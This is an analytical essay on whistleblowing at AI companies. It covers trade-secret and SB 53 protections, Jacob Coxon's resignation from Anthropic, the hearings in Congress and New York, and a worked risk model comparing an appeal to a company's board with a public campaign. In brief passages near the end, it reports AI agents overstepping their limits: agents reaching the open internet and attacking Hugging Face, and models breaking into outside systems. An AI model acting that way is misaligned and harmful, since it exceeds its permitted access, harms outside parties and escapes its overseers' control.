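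Taking this concern to the government would carry another risk, because details of how a company tests its models could well be trade secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research group, explains that federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. She would probably have this immunity for the skipped test but not for the shortened testing. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

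Her worry about the industry barely fits any of these rules. At OpenAI, she might raise it as an AI Safety Concern by arguing that a particular release would push rivals to cut their own testing, and the company also invites concerns about its ability to carry out its mission. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's RSP puts the company's recommendations for the whole industry in a separate part. Anthropic does not break its policy if rivals ignore them, though she could report a breach of the commitments about competitors in the RSP's appendix.

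SB 53 doesn't help her with a worry about the race between companies either. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk has to arise from a developer's own work with a model and from a single incident, and a race meets neither condition. An investigator would also have little to uncover, since her managers already know how fast their rivals are moving.

OpenAI says its staff are always free to report concerns to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first, and promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. She could therefore take her worry about the race to a senator with the company's written permission, but she would have no such promise if she told a newspaper.

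OpenAI's survey answers could give the impression that employees are protected if they go to journalists. The Future of Life Institute asked whether the company's policy protected disclosures to outside parties, giving journalists as an example. OpenAI answered that it fully did, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. Its appendix for the European Union says that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest. None of the rules in the table gives an employee in California that protection.

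### Broken rules and judgements about risk

The first two concerns could involve the same danger. A company that skips a required five-day test and a company that never required more than five days may know equally little about their models, but only the first has broken a rule. Some employees were making this argument before SB 53. The Right to Warn signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient" because those protections focus on illegal activity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

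Lawmakers can write broader protections. LawAI points to Illinois, where the law protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, a draft of SB 53 would not have covered an employee who reported that a model gives terrorists extremely effective help with conventional explosives. The final Act appears to have the same gap, because its weapons clause covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even the Illinois standard might not protect an employee worried about shortened testing, since she would still have to identify a specific danger.

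Uncertainty about risk also discourages people before they consider the rules. About half the respondents to AIWI's early survey had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. A senior person in a safety role told AIWI that this uncertainty was an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. Koch suggested that junior staff may work on more concrete problems, but warned that the sample was small.

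Koch said that many insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expected their companies to fix glaring problems. If they are right, most clear breaches never become public, and the concerns that remain are disproportionately about judgement. Employees would then go public mainly about shortened tests, weak security and excessive speed, even if internal channels dealt perfectly with broken rules. The warnings from Kokotajlo and Saunders fit this pattern, since both were mainly about OpenAI's priorities. The clearest allegation of a skipped safety review, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, was in the memo Sutskever sent to directors. These are only a few cases, and they would look much the same if employees found it easier to discuss priorities in public than to accuse somebody of a specific breach.

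### Is open argument at work enough?

The companies respond that people should argue about such judgements openly at work. OpenAI says it values and protects good-faith disagreement. It asks an employee who dislikes a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated the matter properly. If they did, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

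Raising a concern informally with colleagues is often a good choice. Colleagues who know a model can judge a testing schedule better than a compliance officer can, and a formal complaint may only make them defensive. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI staff could disagree openly until the week of their dismissals. Labenz also gave the company substantial credit for improving its outside testing since 2022, with larger teams, automated access and, for some testers, a view of the model's reasoning. OpenAI made these changes without anyone having to prove it had broken a rule, though Labenz did not say that his own complaint had caused them.

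Employees who aren't allowed to see another team's work can't object to it or to how that team interpreted its results. Labenz cited a former OpenAI employee who often could not tell the person at the next desk what he was working on. Labenz also cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company shares some key things only with those who need to know.

Directors may not hear about the argument either. SB 53 requires companies to share reports with them, but not what staff say in research meetings. If staff use the hotline for broken rules and meetings for everything else, the board could receive a complete list of alleged breaches and almost nothing about the disputes that worry safety researchers most. The board might then reasonably conclude that all was well. Anthropic partly fills this gap by sending employees' criticism of its Risk Reports to the board.

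Open argument can also hurt the person who makes it. Koch described an employee who takes a concern to the next manager up when their own manager doesn't share it. The employee sees this as a normal part of work, so they are unlikely to take legal advice or keep notes, but they may get a worse performance review for it. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes deliberately isolating somebody for raising a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". It would be difficult to prove whether a bad review was retaliation or honest feedback.

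AIWI offers a partial alternative called Third Opinion, which helps insiders judge a risk before they decide whether to report it. An insider contacts AIWI anonymously and works out a question that reveals nothing confidential. Together they choose independent experts to answer it. The researcher in the example could ask how many trials it takes to rule out a rare behaviour, and whether automated judges are good enough to recognise it. The experts could tell her that five days of testing is too short, but they could not make her company extend it.

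## Are some warnings about problems that no single board can fix?

Almost none of the internal reporting rules cover a worry that the whole AI industry is moving too fast. That worry led researcher Jacob Coxon to resign from Anthropic in September 2026. He announced his departure on X and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety. He complained that competition pushes every company forward, and it isn't obvious what Anthropic's directors could have done about that.

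### Why Coxon resigned

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. On September 8 he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He meant superintelligence as AI that is far more capable than people, and self-improving as able to build better versions of itself, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

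He thought the two companies were failing in different ways. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

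Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could "kill us all" before 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) gives the full passage. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views within two days.

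He left because of two conclusions rather than any single discovery. In a TIME interview, reprinted by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that "things are speeding up" and that "they're not under control". He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety work. Common Dreams, citing his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he found this work earnest but came to believe no company could develop such systems responsibly.

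His most careful statement about Anthropic comes from an interview in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published the day after he resigned. He had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it might. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in overseeing the models. He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and could help people justify pushing ahead.

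Resigning when he did probably cost Coxon a lot of money. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left after four. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that, according to Nolan, could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his equity in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public.

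It is unclear whether he raised his worries inside the company first. Neither Mills nor Nolan mentions him taking them to a manager, a director or a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or deciding not to. He may have covered this when he testified in New York in October. That hearing lasted more than ten hours, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026), and the press focused on his warnings about the technology.

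Coxon does not appear to have accused Anthropic of breaking a law or its own Responsible Scaling Policy, although several headlines call him a whistleblower, including Mills's and Megyn Kelly's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). If he had used the company's hotline for breaches of that policy, an investigator would have had no alleged breach to examine.

### Anthropic's own people largely agreed

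Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He later clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low (Queally, 2026). He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic had said was happening faster than it expected.

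Hubinger agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about the company. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" and did not announce that he was leaving. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the situation as a trap in which everyone seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone without handing the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger decided this reasoning was good enough to keep working under, but Coxon did not.

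Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also wrote in support but stressed that he was speaking for himself. He said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He argued that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, while researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Within the week, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more time. He said that if slowing down gained an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and researchers used that time to advance alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong could fall greatly (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that AI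 development needed to slow down, though it noted several obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon's posts may have made these statements more urgent, but he did not start the discussion. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had voiced alarm a few days before he resigned. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the pace. Yet OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

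Anthropic's leaders therefore probably already knew most of what Coxon could have told them about the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case at OpenAI was different, because some directors apparently learned enough from his security memo to start questioning executives.

### Doubts about his timeline and motives

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by Coxon's resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That engineer's mistake is a fair reason to be sceptical of insiders who give dates, though it doesn't show that Coxon is wrong.

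Other critics, summarised by Axios, say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours the largest firms. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and giving up his Anthropic equity makes that easier to believe. But he still has OpenAI equity, which would benefit from a general increase in AI valuations. Even so, someone trying to promote a company would be unlikely to accuse it of gambling with people's lives shortly before it sells shares.

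Fortune's reporter objected on more practical grounds that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. This is a problem if the purpose of going public is to change the law, because legislators who read that AI might kill everyone still have to decide what to put in a bill, and frightened voters have to know which bill to support.

### How Congress and New York reacted

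Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of the resignation, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced the bill later that month, but it has not become law.

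Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Lieu had also raised the idea privately with House Democratic leaders. Most of Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance, but others worried that it would compete with existing committees. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same Democrat supported a select committee because other members' staff wouldn't have to learn so much about AI.

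Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrower bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", though in late September he signed an agreement with companies on voluntary safety steps. ABC News describes the agreement as largely allowing the companies to police themselves.

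The New York City Council gave Coxon a longer hearing. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had invited AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered new rules for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon appeared voluntarily on October 5. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena.

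Coxon told the council that, on the industry's current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", with extinction a possible result. He said the companies had a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later, and that AI now wrote most of their code, which staff no longer checked very carefully (Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). He also said that AI could have tremendous benefits, but that things would probably spiral out of control without transparency and safeguards.

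Menin asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was remotely acceptable. Dwyer also said companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

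The council was weighing ten bills. One would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines, much as the SEC does with securities fraud. It would not have rewarded Coxon's original warning, because he had not alleged a violation. Another would require third-party validation of some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city. That would bind every company selling such a system there, whatever its board thought.

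### Why someone would go to legislators instead

Coxon's complaint can be turned into an argument for going public that does not depend on fear of retaliation or distrust of directors.

1. The danger depends on what all the leading companies do, so it remains even if one of them becomes more careful.
2. If one company slows down, its rivals may carry on, and some may speed up to take its place.
3. A board can at most change the conduct of its own company.
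4. Limits that apply to every company have to come from governments, or from an agreement between the companies that each trusts the others to keep.
5. Legislators are more likely to act when voters are worried, and voters cannot respond to a private letter to directors.

Some invented numbers show how much the second step matters. Suppose five companies are racing, and each has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next few years. The chance that at least one of them does is

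1 − 0.97⁵ = 14.1%

Now suppose that greater care would cut a company's own risk from 3% to 1%.

| What happens | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes course | 14.1% |
| One company takes more care | 12.4% |
| One company stops entirely | 11.5% |
| One company stops and the other four speed up, raising their risk to 4% each | 15.1% |
| All five companies take more care | 4.9% |

If one board did everything a worried researcher asked and took more care, the total risk would fall by just under two percentage points, compared with about nine if a law made all five companies take more care. The board could make things worse by stopping if its rivals reacted badly enough. By Coxon's account, this is roughly why Anthropic's staff stay in the race.

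In the earlier model of fear, *B*, the value of fixing the problem, was the same whichever route the employee chose. Here it is about 1.8 points for the board and 9.2 for a successful public campaign. If *p₁* is the chance of persuading the board and *p₂* the chance of getting a law, and the two routes cost the employee the same, going public is better when

*p₂* × 9.2 > *p₁* × 1.8

So *p₂* only has to be about a fifth of *p₁*. Even a researcher who trusted every director and thought the board had a 50% chance of agreeing should prefer a public campaign if it had more than a 10% chance of producing a law.

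Coxon also argued, according to Stanciuc, that private companies should not decide alone to develop such systems. On that view, even a board that could end the race would be the wrong body to settle how much danger everyone else has to accept. The Right to Warn signatories had argued two years earlier that corporate governance was not enough to oversee these companies, but they still wanted boards to receive employees' concerns.

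### What a board could still have done

This argument gives good reasons for telling the public, but its main weakness is that it gives hardly any for not telling the board, since an employee can do both. Coxon had already decided to resign, so he had very little to lose by emailing Anthropic's directors. In the example, even a 50% chance of persuading one board lowers the chance of catastrophe by an average of 0.9 percentage points, which is a large benefit from one email if the catastrophe is human extinction.

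A single company could also fix several of the problems raised in New York. A board could require staff to check AI-written code properly and ask managers every quarter which steps they had skipped in overseeing models. Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face. Better monitoring would help with that even if rivals didn't adopt it. OpenAI's directors could also hold the company to the standard Dwyer described by refusing to approve a training run until someone had made the case for it.

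A board can influence the law as well. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their most advanced products need regulation, and directors can decide how specific the company's proposals are and how hard it lobbies for them. A legislator might reasonably give more weight to a company that asked for limits on its own models than to a former employee who worked there for four months. Anthropic, for example, publicly supported California's SB 53, which also binds its competitors. But companies may also ask for rules that suit them, so it would be unwise to let them draft the law.

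Rivals might not ignore a company that slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated how their models had broken into outside systems, and the heads of three competing companies said within days of each other that the industry should slow. If there were a one-in-five chance that the other four companies would copy a more careful one, persuading a single board would lower the expected risk by about 3.3 points instead of 1.8, and the public campaign in the example would need an 18% chance of success.

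Anthropic's directors also have to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks competitors already create, and they see staff criticism of the report. Coxon thought this kind of reasoning was leading people astray, so he had good reason to take his objection to the directors. They might well have heard it before, but they might have taken it more seriously from someone prepared to give up his equity.

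A single government can't control the whole race either. New York's council cannot control what a company trains in another state, and an American law does not bind Chinese developers. If it were pointless to persuade one board because the others might not follow, it would also be fairly pointless to persuade one city, and Coxon evidently didn't think it was. A city or a country can set an example and make companies answer questions in public, but a board can do some of that too.

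The public route is also less promising than Coxon's 150 million views suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had given versions of the same warning before and received far less attention. Coxon was a little-known engineer, and the replies from Hubinger and Marks probably did a lot to make people take him seriously. Someone planning to resign in the same way should base *p₂* on both his warning and all the earlier ones that few people remember.

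Public posts reach researchers at other companies, whom a letter to directors would miss. Coxon appealed to these researchers, asking whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". A board controls only one company, but researchers move between companies, as he had, and can make the same demand at several of them together. Signatories from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had already tried this in the July letter.

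### Two other resignations

Mrinank Sharma, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". Gizmodo mocked him for leaving the threat vague. No company's board could fix problems on that scale, so in one sense his letter fits the argument, but no legislature could fix them with a bill either. Sharma seems to have been explaining a personal decision more than seeking rules for the industry, and some other resignation posts may be similar.

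Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind does not fit the argument. Turner, a research scientist, first objected to Google selling cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security after the department's officers killed at least two people in January 2026. His campaign grew into an effort to prevent a Google contract with the Pentagon that he considered unethical. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes fighting the company's policy change from inside and leaving when that failed.

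Turner told the New York council that he had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for the contract's terms and oversight of the deal. Google signed before its senior policy staff had finished their review. On his Substack, turntrout, he wrote that the proposal had been left to "wilt unattended". Hassabis and DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the pledge's signatories should explain themselves, renounce it or quit. Hassabis maintained that the company's principles had not changed.

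Google could have dealt with Turner's complaint on its own by refusing the contract or insisting on his terms. The Pentagon might then have bought a similar system from a rival, so a refusal would not necessarily have kept AI out of weapons. But Turner also objected to Google breaking its word, and a refusal would have prevented that whatever its competitors did. He cites Anthropic as a company that defended its limits on military use.

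He also tried seriously to resolve his concerns inside Google. He wanted to find out whether "someone powerful will say 'no'" when things get bad enough, and wrote that he "tested that for months". He appealed to the head of the laboratory, who does not have the final say at Google. Alphabet's directors could have asked why Google was signing before its staff had finished reading the proposal.
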